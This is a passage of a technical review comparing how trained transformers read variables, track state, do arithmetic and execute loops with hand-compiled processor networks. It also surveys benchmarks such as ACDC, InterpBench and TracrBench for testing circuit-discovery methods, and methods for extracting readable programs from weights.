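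The proof concerns networks with a single, infinitely wide hidden layer, because there is a formula for what gradient descent produces in that case. Each output is a weighted sum of the answers in the training data. Examples that match the current state get a positive weight, and the others get a negative one. If a bit should be 1, the matching example raises the output, and any non-matching examples that also set this bit lower it. For addition, the output stays positive with up to three of these non-matching examples, and there is never more than one. The output is therefore above zero exactly when the correct bit is 1.

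An individual network still varies randomly around this formula because its weights start at random values. Back de Luca and colleagues therefore average the outputs of many separately trained networks and round the result to 0 or 1 after every step. For addition, multiplication and rearranging bits, the number of networks they need grows with the square of the number of bits. With enough networks, the whole computation is exact with high probability. They checked the theory on rearranging bits, using networks with 50,000 hidden units.

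These conditions are far from how anyone trains a language model. The networks have no attention, and the proof needs infinite width. The encoding makes all the training examples orthogonal to minimize interference between them. Memory has a fixed size, so a larger memory requires training a new network.

The training examples are the rules of the algorithm, so the network doesn't have to discover them, but it does have to learn to apply them together in combinations it has never seen. In this respect, the result is closer to ALTA's step-by-step training than to the experiments that provide only answers. Back de Luca and colleagues leave open whether a network could work out the rules from partial inputs and outputs, and whether their proof extends to transformers.

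## Mechanisms found in models trained on code

A machine that runs programs must repeatedly read its memory, update its state, do arithmetic and find the next instruction. Researchers have used causal interventions to find out how trained networks do some of these jobs. They have mostly studied the jobs in separate networks and on simplified tasks, so trained networks have to be compared with hand-built processors one part at a time.

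### Reading a variable

Wu, Geiger and Millière (2025), in *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?*, trained a transformer to find the value of a variable in a short program. The programs have 16 assignments and a query. This is a shortened example:

```
b = 8
d = 2
q = b
e = d
z = q
#z:
```

The answer is 8, because z equals q, q equals b and b equals 8. The lines about d and e are distractors. Chains have up to four assignments. The network has 12 layers and 37.8 million weights, and was trained only on such programs. It got more than 99.9% of new ones right.

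Accuracy rose in two jumps. In the first 800 training steps, the network learned only that the answer is a digit and got about 12% right. It then reached 56%, mostly by answering with the number on the first line. This shortcut often works because longer chains tend to start near the top. Accuracy began rising again around step 14,000, as the network learned to follow the chains. Five more training runs from different random starts went through the same phases.

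Wu and colleagues found the mechanism by activation patching between pairs of programs that differed only in the number at the start of the chain. In programs where the first-line shortcut fails, the number moves along the chain. In the example, it would go from `b = 8` to `q = b`, then to `z = q`, and finally to the query. A head in layer 6 makes most of the first move, and heads in layers 7, 8 and 9 make the next two. Three heads in layer 11 bring the number to the last position. One of the heads in layer 8 takes part in two moves, so the network reuses some of its components.

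This closely resembles a hand-built lookup, with the variable's name as the address and the number as the contents. Names and numbers occupy different parts of the residual stream, as variables do in Tracr. Swapping only the part that encodes the number had the predicted effect in 92% of cases, compared with 87% for the part that encodes the name.

The network doesn't store all the variables' values in one place. Wu and colleagues trained classifiers to read every variable's value from the vector at the end of each line, and the best one got the full list right only 8.9% of the time. They suggest that the network tracks only the values it needs. However, it processes the program from left to right, so at `q = b` it can't yet determine which variable the query will name. It presumably resolves the distractors too and stores each result at its own line. Loom also spreads its memory over many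 columns.

Unlike a compiled lookup, the trained network keeps a shortcut from earlier in training. When the answer is on the first line, an early layer copies it straight to the end, and the chain-following heads override this only when necessary. The shortcut works only for programs of about the length used in training. With fewer than 14 or more than 17 lines, accuracy drops sharply if the answer is on the first line but stays high if it is further down.

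The network also solved chains of up to 13 assignments when the answer wasn't near the top. A relay that passes the number along one link at a time through layers 6 to 9 can't explain this. Even in chains of four, the patching signal disappears after the second assignment. The network may join several links at once or work partly by elimination. If the test programs had the usual 16 assignments, a chain of 13 would leave only three other lines, so there would be few wrong numbers to choose from.

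Wu and colleagues review earlier work that found related mechanisms in larger models. Davies and colleagues traced variable binding in LLaMA-13B to nine attention heads and one MLP. Feng and Steinhardt found that language models attach matching vectors to an entity and its attribute, and that these vectors still work when moved to a different task. The models seem to create these vectors as they read, whereas a processor's addresses exist before the program starts.

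Memory must also return a variable's latest value after the variable changes. The assignment programs hardly test this, because each one defines a fixed graph of variables. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (2026) comes closer to testing it, using texts that describe where objects are and then how they are moved. It identifies four groups of attention heads that account for much of a model's behaviour on these texts.

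### Updating the state

In *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, Li, Guo and Andreas (2025) studied state tracking using sequences of rearrangements, like the variable swaps that a fixed-depth transformer probably can't track at every length. They trained language models to give the order of three or five objects after each of 100 rearrangements. Most of the experiments started from Pythia-160M, a 160-million-parameter model already trained on ordinary text.

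A model could apply the rearrangements one at a time, with one more in each layer. Or it could combine them in pairs over successive rounds, as Merrill and Sabharwal's looped network does. Li, Guo and Andreas used patching to distinguish these methods. They changed the first rearrangement, which changed the final answer. Then, after a chosen layer, they restored the original values at every position up to some point. This repairs the answer only if it includes the position that now carries the effect of the first rearrangement. In a sequence of eight, that position would be:

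| Layers completed | One at a time | In pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 3 | 4 | 8 |

The trained models fit the doubling pattern in the last column, and none showed signs of processing the rearrangements one at a time. They have far fewer than 100 layers, so they couldn't have handled 100 rearrangements at one per layer anyway. The doubling is the more informative result because it matches a specific algorithm theorists had already described.

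Some of the models also use a shortcut based on parity, which is whether a rearrangement takes an even or odd number of swaps. Counting the odd rearrangements gives the parity of the total, which rules out half of the 120 possible orders of five objects. These models have attention heads that pick out the odd rearrangements, and they find the rest of the answer by combining rearrangements in groups. Patching their middle layers produces answers that are wrong specifically in parity, as the hypothesis predicts.

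Two models that differ only in the order of their training examples can learn different methods. Which method a model learns depends more on its architecture and starting weights than on its size. Models that use the shortcut generally do worse on longer sequences, although the accuracy of both kinds falls steeply somewhere past the training length. Li, Guo and Andreas could also steer models toward the shortcut by first training them to predict only "even" or "odd".

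They caution that a model using one of these algorithms must show that algorithm's patching pattern, but that the pattern doesn't prove the model uses the algorithm. Merrill and Sabharwal's depth measurements on trained networks independently support the idea that models combine in groups.

A SUBLEQ machine has to finish one instruction before it starts the next. Combining rearrangements in groups avoids this because any two rearrangements make a single one that is no harder to represent. Most pairs of instructions don't combine this simply, especially when the result of one determines which instruction comes next. The sequences in these experiments also contained no code, so it remains open whether language models use the same method on real code.

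### Doing arithmetic

Hand-built processors do arithmetic on bits and get every case right. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) looked for an equivalent mechanism in four language models with 6 to 70 billion weights. They did not fine-tune any of the models for arithmetic. The prompts were short calculations such as "226 − 68 =". In Llama 3 8B, the model they describe in most detail, each number up to 1,000 is a single token.

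Patching showed that a few attention heads bring the two numbers and the operator to the last position, where MLPs in the second half of the network produce the answer. This circuit accounts for 96% of the model's performance on the prompts. Within those MLPs, about 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5% of the total, are enough.

Most of these neurons respond to a simple pattern. One is active when the result of a subtraction lies between 150 and 180, and it makes those answers more likely. As a simplified example, suppose the correct answer is 158, a second neuron makes results ending in 8 more likely, and a third does the same for results between 140 and 160. Then 158 is the only result that all three make more likely. Nikankin and colleagues call this combination a "bag of heuristics". They matched 91% of the most important neurons to at least one such pattern.

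Interventions support this explanation. Switching off all the neurons for one pattern reduced accuracy on calculations that fit the pattern by 29 percentage points on average, from about 95%, and had less effect on other calculations. When the 25 neurons per layer that best matched a given calculation were switched off in Pythia-6.9B, the model got almost every answer wrong. Earlier checkpoints of the same model gave similar results, so the heuristics do not seem to have replaced another method during training.

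Unlike Loom's exact subtraction, the bag of heuristics sometimes fails, mainly because the relevant neurons give the right answer too little support. Granite did arithmetic poorly before it received a compiled circuit, as one would expect if it used a method like this, but that doesn't show how it calculates.

Tianyi Zhou and colleagues found in 2024 that language models fine-tuned on addition represent numbers partly by their place in repeating cycles, such as odd and even. Nikankin and colleagues accept this but consider it only one part of a larger mechanism. They also cite small networks that learned recognisable algorithms when trained only on modular or binary arithmetic. Transformers can therefore learn such algorithms, but the four language models didn't use one for these calculations. Nikankin and colleagues acknowledge that models that read numbers one digit at a time might use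 one, because methods such as carrying depend on separate digits.

### Finding the next instruction

A hand-built processor stores the address of its next instruction, but it is harder to see what a language model does instead when it predicts a program's output directly. *From Brewing into Resolution* (Chen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) compares loops with unrolled versions of the same code. For example, `for i in range(3): x = x + 1` has the same effect as writing `x = x + 1` three times. A processor would perform the same additions in both cases, but language models often treat the two forms differently. In earlier tests by Orvalho and Kwiatkowska, unrolling loops reduced accuracy more than any other rewrite that kept the program's behavior the same.

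Chen and colleagues mainly studied Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, using programs with one-digit answers. After each layer, they checked whether a simple classifier could read the answer from the vector at the last position. They also pasted that vector into a run on a prompt without the code, to see whether the remaining layers could produce the answer from it. On average, the classifier succeeded 10.7 layers earlier than the remaining layers did, a gap of 38% of the model's depth. The classifier alone would therefore have suggested that the model finished its work earlier than it did.

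The answer became readable at about the same depth whether the program used a loop or its unrolled version. The two forms differed later, when the model turned the answer into something its remaining layers could use. In programs with two variables, Chen and colleagues traced this difference to late MLPs. MLPs also produce the answers in the arithmetic circuit. These results concern how an answer develops, so they can't show whether the model has anything like a program counter.

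Interventions can also affect how a model writes a loop. In *CodeCircuit* (2026), a model wrote a binary search with the line `high = mid`, which can make the search run forever. Switching off one internal feature made the model write the correct `high = mid - 1`. This is a single example, and a model can write a correct loop without executing it.

A model's choice of the next instruction is easier to observe if the model writes an execution trace. Meta's FAIR CodeGen Team trained its 32-billion-parameter Code World Model, described in *CWM* (2025), on traces of more than 120 million Python functions, among other data. The model alternates between writing the line that Python executes and the state of the local variables. After the line `y = x + 1` with x equal to 3, for example, it writes that x is unchanged and y is 4. Percepta's network also keeps its state in the text it generates, but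 Code World Model learned the rules of execution from examples.

*Debugging code world models* (Rahmani, 2026) separates a model's choice of the next line from its updates to the variables. The test programs have 8 to 128 lines, each of which rearranges the values of five variables. The model's accuracy collapses beyond 64 lines, usually because it writes a line that isn't the next one in the program, which makes every later state wrong. When Rahmani supplied the correct line at each step, leaving the model only to update the variables, it still got 90% of the final states right after 128 steps. If errors at different steps are independent, its accuracy is about 99.9% per step.

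So the model updates its state quite reliably but loses its place in the program. These programs have no branches, so the next line is always the one below. Repeated lines may cause the errors. Five variables allow only 120 different rearrangements, so a program of 128 lines must contain duplicates, and a model that finds its place by looking for the line it has just written could end up at the wrong copy. Zhou and colleagues' networks had the same difficulty copying strings with repeated symbols. A stored program counter would avoid the problem, since every line has its own address. This evidence is behavioural, though, and doesn't show how the model finds the next line.

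On ordinary short programs, the model makes different errors. It predicted 85.0% of outputs correctly on CruxEval-O and 91.4% on HumanEval, two standard sets of Python functions. Strings made up 46% of the outputs on CruxEval-O but 73% of the wrong answers. When Rahmani tested five nested function calls, the model made no mistakes on numbers, lists and other non-string data, though the test had only ten programs per type. On strings, it got only 25% right, even though it was 95.3% accurate on the individual functions. If errors were independent, it would have got about 79% right after five calls.

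Rahmani attributes the problem to tokenization. The characters "-." alone form a single token, but that token doesn't occur in the tokenized string "a-.-.b". A model that has to split the string at "-." therefore can't find the separator by matching tokens. Hand-built machines avoid this because their builders choose an encoding in which equal values always have the same representation.

Writing a trace can also take many tokens. On HumanEval, 4.1% of the programs reached the 8,000-token limit before the trace was complete. It is unclear how much traces help with other coding tasks. Rahmani cites one study in which training on traces made code understanding worse and two with mixed results. In a fourth, models wrote accurate traces but improved little at generating code, so a model can apparently learn to imitate an interpreter without using that ability elsewhere.

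### Whether loops act like processor cycles

A looped transformer that emulates a processor executes one instruction per pass. *Inside the Loop* (Sesodia, Sock and colleagues, 2026) tested whether training leads to similar behavior. The task connects 16 nodes in a ring. The prompt lists the connections in random order, then gives a starting node and a number of steps, and the network has to name the node it reaches. This is much like following a chain of assignments.

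One experiment compared a block of four layers, looped eight times, with an ordinary network of 32 separate layers. At one learning rate, the looped network learned the task in all five training runs, while the ordinary network never did, despite having eight times as many weights. At a lower rate, the ordinary network succeeded in four of five runs. Looping therefore makes the solution easier to find but isn't necessary.

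The two networks also work differently inside. When the task has four steps, the looped network reaches the intermediate nodes in order, a few layers apart, and has the answer by layer 16, the end of the fourth loop. It therefore advances about one step per loop. The ordinary network shows no sign of any node beyond the start until layer 26, and then all of them appear within five layers. Sesodia and colleagues also replaced the looped network's state partway through with the state from a prompt with a different starting node, then let the remaining loops finish. They conclude from these tests that the network uses the intermediate nodes to get its answer.

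The number of steps a network completes per loop depends on how many loops it has available, and can also vary within a single network. *Shared Weights, Selected Computations* (2026) found that on a similar task with eight steps and eight loops, the network mostly advanced one node per loop on some inputs and two on others. *Step-resolved data attribution for looped transformers* (2026) describes a looped network for parity whose internal states fall into a few groups, so a small table can convert each group to an answer. This looks like a finite-state machine, but the table came from a narrow set of inputs with alternating bits.

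All of these networks were trained on a single task, but Huginn and Ouro are looped models trained on ordinary text. Huginn, with 3.5 billion weights, repeats a core of four layers and adds the original input on every pass. Ouro repeats its entire stack of layers four times, and its training rewards a good prediction at the end of each loop.

Blayney, Arroyo and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models*, ran four such models for up to 128 loops. Three of them, including Huginn, quickly settled into a cycle in which each layer produced nearly the same output on every pass, while the fourth, Ouro, kept drifting. Each loop seems closer to revising an answer than to executing a new instruction, because it often goes through the same stages as an entire ordinary model, from mixing information between tokens to refining the prediction. The three that settled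 might still do some computing in the early loops and then stop, since a SUBLEQ machine repeats its state like this only once it has reached its halt instruction.

Lu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Chain-of-Thought?*, also looked for intermediate results in Huginn and found limited evidence of a readable chain of steps. Running more loops improved Huginn's answers only slightly, and it still did far worse than models that write out their reasoning.

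Causal tests support the same conclusion. *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (Wang and Reid, 2026) identifies directions in the residual stream that represent particular concepts, such as Italy in a question about the currency of "the country shaped like a boot", and then adds, removes or swaps those concepts. In Ouro, an edit has to continue through all the remaining loops because each loop tends to rebuild the original content. In Huginn, an edit affects only about the next two passes. Concepts last longer than that only because the model recomputes them from the input, which it receives again on every pass.

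If someone changed a variable between two passes in Loom, every later instruction that read it would use the new value until the program overwrote it. Huginn and Ouro don't store content this way, at least for the concepts tested. Wang and Reid didn't ask the models to run code, so the loops might behave differently when they do.

### How far the comparison reaches

Most of the detailed evidence comes from small networks. The looped network that follows the ring has 3.2 million weights, and the one that reads variables has 37.8 million. Qwen3-235B, an open model that Meta used to generate training data for Code World Model in 2025, has 235 billion, more than 6,000 times as many as the variable-reading network. Developers of the leading coding models keep the weights private, so outside researchers can't run patching experiments on them. The arithmetic study covers scale best, with the same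 kind of mechanism found in models with 6 to 70 billion weights. It is not known whether frontier models work the same way for the other parts.

| Part of a hand-built machine | Trained counterpart | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Reading memory by address | Heads look up variables by name and pass on their values, alongside an older shortcut | Strong, but the detail comes from one small network |
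| Updating the state after each instruction | Models combine rearrangements in groups that double in size | Good for small models, untested on code |
| Exact binary arithmetic | Many neurons each favour a range or pattern of answers | Strong for short calculations in models of up to 70 billion weights |
| Program counter | Code World Model writes out the next line but loses its place in long programs | Behavioural only |
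| Jumps and loops in the program | Qwen2.5-Coder-7B processes loops and unrolled code differently in later layers | Indirect |
| One instruction per pass | Small looped networks advance about one or two steps per loop | Moderate, from networks trained on a single task |
| Memory that lasts between passes | Ouro and Huginn rebuild or recompute content | Causal, but from tests without code |

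## Testing interpretability methods on transformers with known programs

Most of the evidence about how trained networks read variables, track state and do arithmetic comes from causal interventions. Nobody can check these conclusions against the truth, because there is no independent record of what the networks compute. Researchers often test new methods on circuits that others found by hand, but those circuits may be wrong too. One popular test case is the circuit that identifies who receives a gift in sentences about two people in GPT-2 Small, a 2019 language model. In *InterpBench*, Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) found that some parts outside this circuit affect the answer more than some parts inside it. When they replaced the output of the first feed-forward block, which the circuit's discoverers had not studied, the answer changed 99.9% of the time.

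The builder of a compiled transformer knows which parts run the program, so they can score a circuit-finding method by comparing the circuit it finds with those parts.

### Scoring a circuit

Take the network that Tracr compiles to compute the fraction of symbols so far that are "x". It has two layers, each with one attention head and one feed-forward block. Any component can read what an earlier one wrote to the residual stream, so there are 15 possible connections between the input, the four components and the output. The program needs four of them:

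| Connection | What it carries |
|---|---|
| Input → block 1 | The symbol at each position |
| Input → head 2 | The position numbers, which determine where the head looks |
| Block 1 → head 2 | `is_x` |
| Head 2 → output | `fraction` |

Suppose a method returns five connections. Three are correct, and two are spurious (from head 1 to head 2 and from block 1 to the output). It also misses the true connection from the input to head 2. The method has therefore found 3 of the 4 true connections (75%) and wrongly included 2 of the 11 others (18%).

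These figures depend on how many connections the method returns, which the user can usually adjust. Researchers therefore try many settings and combine the results into one number, the area under the ROC curve (AUC). For a method that ranks all the connections, the AUC is the probability that a random true connection ranks above a random spurious one. The example has 4 true connections and 11 spurious ones, which make 44 pairs. If the three correct connections rank first, two spurious ones next and the missed one sixth, the true connection ranks higher in 42 of the pairs and the AUC is 0.95. If the missed connection ranks last, the AUC is 0.75. A random ranking has an AUC of 0.5 on average, and a perfect one has an AUC of 1.

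This kind of score counts all mistakes equally. The spurious connection from head 1 is harmless because that head does nothing, but without the missed connection, head 2 can't identify which positions come earlier. Bayat Makou and colleagues review evidence that a large overlap between two circuits doesn't guarantee faithfulness, which is a circuit's ability to reproduce the network's behaviour when the rest of the network is switched off.

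### Automatic circuit discovery on Tracr networks

*Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) introduced ACDC, a method that automates the search for circuits. ACDC starts at the output and works backwards. For each connection into a component, it replaces the value the connection carries, either with zero or with the value from a run on a different input, and measures how much the output changes. If the change is below a chosen threshold, ACDC permanently deletes the connection.

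They tested it on the "x" network and on a compiled network that reverses lists. Because they treated each head's queries, keys and values separately, the true circuits had 10 and 15 connections. They also adapted two older methods. Subnetwork probing uses gradient descent to learn which components the network can do without. Head importance scoring ranks components by how strongly the output responds to small changes in them. The AUCs were:

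| Network | Replacement | ACDC | Subnetwork probing | Head importance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fraction of "x" | Another input | 0.679 | 0.525 | 0.679 |
| Fraction of "x" | Zero | 1.000 | 0.829 | 0.679 |
| Reverse | Another input | 0.200 | 0.193 | 0.577 |
| Reverse | Zero | 1.000 | 0.801 | 0.577 |

With zeros, ACDC recovered both circuits perfectly. With values from another input, it did badly on the reversal network. (Scores can fall well below 0.5 partly because Conmy and colleagues filled the gaps between settings in the least favourable way.)

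Zeros probably work well here because the unused parts of a compiled network already write zeros, so replacing their output changes nothing. With values from another input, ACDC can mistake a connection for unnecessary because it carries the same value in both runs. Conmy and colleagues had to randomise the position vectors in the second input, because ACDC otherwise missed every part of the circuit that depends only on position.

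On trained language models, zeros were the worse choice. On the GPT-2 circuit for gift sentences, ACDC's AUC fell from 0.869 with values from another input to 0.539 with zeros. It also fell on the two other hand-found circuits, from 0.853 to 0.701 and from 0.982 to 0.906. Tuning ACDC only on compiled networks would therefore have led to the wrong setting for trained ones. The choice of replacement also matters for other methods, and according to *CircuitKIT* (2026), a software toolkit for circuit research, it can even reverse their ranking.

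### A larger set of programs

Two networks are too few for a fair test, but RASP programs are slow to write. *TracrBench* (Thurnherr and Scheurer, 2024) collects 121 programs with their compiled networks. The largest network has 2.7 million weights. Most of the programs have only three to ten RASP operations, though one has 43.

Thurnherr and Scheurer hoped that language models could write the programs. Given 20 examples and up to five attempts per task, GPT-4 Turbo wrote 57 of 101 programs correctly, mostly the easy ones. It solved 96% of the same tasks in Python. Thurnherr and Scheurer wrote the remaining programs by hand. The difficulty of getting models to write these programs is probably less of an obstacle now, because the AI agents that Mehta and colleagues tested in 2026 could write exact weights directly.

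TracrBench provides test cases but doesn't score any interpretability methods on them. Thurnherr and Scheurer advise against developing methods on these networks because compiled weights are too different from trained ones.

### Too clean to be a fair test

A compiled network is unusually easy to interpret. Its variables never overlap, most of its weights and activations are zero, its attention is almost hard, and some of its components do nothing. A method could succeed on compiled networks just by looking for nonzero values. Trained networks, by contrast, seem to store more variables than they have dimensions by letting the variables overlap, which researchers call superposition.

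Lindner and colleagues tried to make compiled networks more realistic by compressing them. They trained a single matrix that maps the residual stream to fewer dimensions, and left all the other weights as Tracr had set them. Every layer writes to the smaller stream through this matrix and reads from it through the matrix's transpose. They trained the matrix to make the compressed network match the original network's final output and the output of each of its layers.

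Compression reduced the "x" network from 14 dimensions to 6 with essentially no loss of accuracy. At 8 dimensions, it mostly kept separate directions for the variables the program needs and dropped the other letters, which don't affect the answer. The directions for the position numbers overlapped, as did those for `is_x` and the input coordinate for the letter "x", which contain nearly the same information.

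A compressed sorting network still sorted almost perfectly, but the average cosine similarity between its layer outputs and those of the original compiled network was only about 0.8, where 1 would mean that they pointed in the same direction. Lindner and colleagues traced the difference to the variable that holds each symbol's position in the sorted list. The compressed network seems to compute this variable but store it as a single number, whereas the compiled network uses a categorical encoding. Tracr's labels therefore no longer describe the compressed network exactly.

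Gupta and colleagues add that compression leaves the overall structure unchanged, so a component that did nothing in the compiled network still does nothing in the compressed one.

### Training a network to hold a known circuit

For InterpBench, Gupta and colleagues instead train new networks from scratch and force them to use the same circuit as a compiled network. The method builds on interchange intervention training, which Atticus Geiger and colleagues introduced. An interchange intervention is activation patching with a value taken from a second input.

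One program sorts "cab" by first computing each letter's target position, which gives (2, 0, 1). For "abc", the positions are (0, 1, 2), which leave every letter in place. If the compiled network runs on "cab" with the target positions from "abc", it outputs "cab".

The training goes as follows:

1. Match each component in the compiled network's circuit to a component in the same layer of the new network. The new network has up to four heads per layer, so some of its heads have no match.
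2. Pick two inputs and one component of the circuit, and perform the same interchange on both networks. Adjust the new network's weights so that its output is closer to the compiled network's. In the example, it should also output "cab".
3. Pick a component of the new network that has no match, and replace its output with the value from the second input. Adjust the weights so that the network still gives the correct answer for the first input.
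4. Run the new network normally and adjust the weights towards the correct answer.
5. Repeat with other inputs and components until the network passes all the tests on separate validation data.

Gupta and colleagues added step 3. Without it, unmatched components can do part of the computation even when the matched ones behave correctly. In networks trained without this step, components outside the circuit often changed the output. With it, no such component changed more than 9% of outputs in any of the 16 main networks, and most changed none. For later networks, Gupta and colleagues replaced several unmatched components at once, because a network could otherwise have a backup that becomes active only when another part fails.

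This training avoids the problem with the compressed sorting network. An interchange swaps the new network's own internal values, so it doesn't matter whether the network stores a target position as one number or many.

The resulting networks look much more like ordinary ones than compiled networks do. For the "x" task, Gupta and colleagues compared the distribution of weights in one matrix with that of a normally trained network. The KL divergence, which is zero for identical distributions, was 6.87 for the compiled network and 0.16 for the new one. ACDC's behavior on the new networks was also closer to its behavior on ordinary ones. As its threshold varied, the accuracy of the circuits it found in the new networks had a correlation of 0.80 with the accuracy of those it found in ordinary networks, compared with 0.57 for compiled networks.

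InterpBench's networks are more realistic than compiled ones, but their known circuits are very good approximations rather than exact descriptions of how they work. The circuits hold up under the interchanges used in training, but less well under other interventions. When Gupta and colleagues replaced everything outside the "x" network's circuit with its average value, none of the outputs were within 0.05 of the right fraction, and 84% were within 0.25, a loose margin for a number between 0 and 1. Classification networks kept between 63% and 100% of their accuracy. Gupta and colleagues note that replacing so many values at once can put any network into states that never occur in normal use.

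### Which methods did well

InterpBench has 86 networks, 85 based on Tracr programs (59 of them from TracrBench) and one on the GPT-2 circuit for gift sentences. Gupta and colleagues scored five methods on 16 of these networks: ACDC, two forms of subnetwork probing, edge attribution patching, and edge attribution patching with integrated gradients. Edge attribution patching uses gradients to estimate the effect of replacing each connection, without testing the connections one by one. A gradient describes only very small changes, so the integrated gradients version averages gradients taken at several points between the two runs.

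| ACDC compared with | Chance that ACDC scores higher | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Subnetwork probing on components | 0.742 | 0.0004 |
| Subnetwork probing on connections | 0.541 | 0.028 |
| Edge attribution patching | 0.910 | 0.00006 |
| The same with integrated gradients | 0.555 | 0.099 |

The middle column compares the scores of two randomly chosen networks, one for each method, so 0.5 means no difference. ACDC clearly beats plain edge attribution patching and probing on components. Its advantage over probing on connections is too small to matter much, and the difference between ACDC and integrated gradients is not statistically significant.

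The benchmark may partly explain the poor result for plain edge attribution patching. Gupta and colleagues noticed that their networks had very small gradients, possibly because they had trained the networks until they passed every test. Methods that rely on gradients might do better on ordinary networks.

In *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026), Tan, Maynard and colleagues treated a transformer's connections as a graph and trained a second neural network to predict which of them belong to the circuit. They trained it on 25 networks with known circuits and tested it on 16 others, where its median AUC was 0.946. They also adapted PGExplainer, a method for explaining neural networks that process graphs, which doesn't need known circuits to learn from. It scored 0.950, so learning from other networks' circuits brought no visible advantage here.

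Even a method that scores this high can misrank many connections in a large network. If 1,500 connections lie outside the circuit, an AUC of 0.946 means that, on average, about 80 of them rank above a true connection.

Tan and colleagues also found that many of InterpBench's networks are duplicates. Of the 84 they considered, they removed 48 because their circuits were the same as those of eight others. One more network was defective. They also tried to add 30 programs from TracrBench, but one took too long to compile and 21 produced trained networks that didn't reproduce the program's behaviour. The remaining programs may therefore be the ones that networks can most easily be trained to reproduce.

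### Same answers, different programs

Finding the right connections doesn't reveal what the components compute. InterpBench includes separate networks that square each number, cube it or take its cosine. Each program is a single element-wise step, which needs only a feed-forward block, so a perfect list of connections wouldn't distinguish the programs.

In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) used known programs to test a method for checking whether two networks run the same program, without identifying that program. They wrote six RASP programs that check whether a list contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four sort the list first, and two look for duplicates by counting. They used Gupta and colleagues' training method to make 100 different networks for each program. All 600 are at least 96% accurate, so it is hard to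 tell them apart by their answers.

The method compares two networks by first making altered versions of each, changing only parts that don't affect its behaviour. It then checks whether a network's internal values are more similar to those of its own altered version or to those of the other network. The score is 0 if the altered version is always more similar, and 1 if it is more similar only half the time, in which case the two networks probably run the same program. Pairs that ran the same program scored high. Different sorting programs scored 0.43 on average, and a sorting program paired with a counting one scored 0.01. The method thus distinguished all six programs and also detected that the sorting programs were related.

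### What a pass or a failure is worth

Thurnherr and Scheurer argue that a method that can interpret trained transformers should also work on compiled ones, though the reverse need not be true. Gupta and colleagues similarly argue for InterpBench that a method that can't find the circuit in a tiny single-task network is unlikely to find one in a large language model. On this view, failing such a test counts against a method, but passing it only clears what Lindner and colleagues call a "minimum bar".

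This is a sensible default, but ACDC is a partial counterexample. When it replaced activations with values from another input, it failed on the compiled reversal network but did well on GPT-2, at least as judged by circuits that people had found by hand. A failure counts against a method only if it doesn't come from a peculiarity of the test network, such as unusually small gradients or components that write exact zeros.

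A pass is less informative, because even InterpBench's networks differ from language models in important ways. Each performs only one task, while a language model uses the same components for a huge number of tasks. They also use Tracr's architecture, which lacks normalisation, the step that forced Sah to redesign circuits for Granite and Qwen. Bayat Makou and colleagues mention continuing concerns that results on synthetic networks may not carry over to trained ones, and point to MIB, a 2025 benchmark by Aaron Mueller and colleagues that includes both kinds. The trained models' true mechanisms are unknown, so researchers have to use measures such as faithfulness instead.

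## Using hand-built programs to search trained models

Tracr turns a program into weights. Several groups have instead tried to recover a program from trained weights. They use RASP because its operations give them a set of simple descriptions to try on each attention head and feed-forward block.

### Training a transformer that converts into code

*Learning Transformer Programs* (Friedman, Wettig and Chen, 2023) restricts a transformer so that any network produced by training corresponds to a readable program. Each variable has its own part of the residual stream, as in Tracr. An attention head reads one variable as its query, one as its key and one as its value. For each value the query variable can take, a table gives the one value of the key variable that matches, and the head attends only to the nearest matching position. Other heads count matches. A feed-forward block reads two variables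 and looks up its output in a table.

Training normally makes many small changes to the weights, which doesn't work if a head must either read a variable or ignore it. Friedman and colleagues therefore train the probability of each option. At first the network can mix several options, but the mixing decreases until one option in each choice has nearly all the probability. They then keep the most likely options and convert the network into Python code that computes exactly the same function, so nobody has to check whether the code describes the network faithfully.

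They tested the method on the tasks that Weiss and colleagues had used for RASP, with inputs of at most 8 symbols, or 16 for brackets. These are the best networks they found:

| Task | Symbols correct | Layers | Heads per layer | Lines of Python |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse | 99.8% | 3 | 8 | 713 |
| Count each letter | 100% | 1 | 4 | 160 |
| Count the equally frequent letters | 98.4% | 3 | 4 | 423 |
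| Sort | 99.8% | 3 | 8 | 635 |
| List letters by frequency | 75.7% | 3 | 8 | 666 |
| Check one type of bracket | 99.3% | 3 | 8 | 892 |
| Check two types of bracket | 99.1% | 3 | 4 | 733 |

Most of the programs are accurate, but they are much longer than the ones people write. Reversal takes three lines of RASP and a network with two layers of one head each.

The learned programs also use different methods from the RASP programs. In a smaller sorting network, one head attends to a 1 from positions near the start of the sequence and to a 4 from later positions. Finding a 1 makes the network more likely to output 1 in the first positions. The learned program combines many such signals, whereas the RASP program counts, for each symbol, how many others are smaller.

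The restricted network can represent the RASP solution for reversal, but training fails to find it. Friedman and colleagues tested a network with two layers of one head each on reversing up to 16 symbols. Trained from a random start, it got about 24% of the symbols right. When they set the attention heads and the feed-forward block's choice of inputs by hand and trained the rest, accuracy reached 99.9% in two of three runs. When training also had to find which variables the second head should read, accuracy was 14–20%.

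The method can also handle some natural language. At finding names of people, places and organisations in news sentences, the best restricted network scored 76.1 on F1, a measure that combines precision and recall. The best ordinary transformer scored 70.5. One of the restricted network's heads copies a category of the previous word, and if that category includes prepositions such as "at", the network is more likely to label the name as a place. But ordinary transformers were usually better on the RASP tasks, and with longer inputs and more symbols, the gap exceeded 50 percentage points in the hardest case.

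In *Weights to Code*, Zhang, Bi and colleagues (2026) adapt this approach to arithmetic. Every variable in their Discrete Transformer is a single number. Attention heads only copy numbers between positions, and each small feed-forward network turns two numbers into a third. After training, Zhang and colleagues test whether each head looks back a fixed distance or picks the largest or smallest number in a window. For each feed-forward network, they search for a formula that fits its inputs and outputs. They then work backwards from the transformer's output to assemble the program.

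For example, one network computes whether the last two bits differ. An attention head copies the previous bit, y, and a feed-forward network combines it with the current bit, x. The extracted code contains coefficients such as 3.57 and −0.41, but it simplifies to x + y − 2xy, which is 1 if the bits differ and 0 if they are the same.

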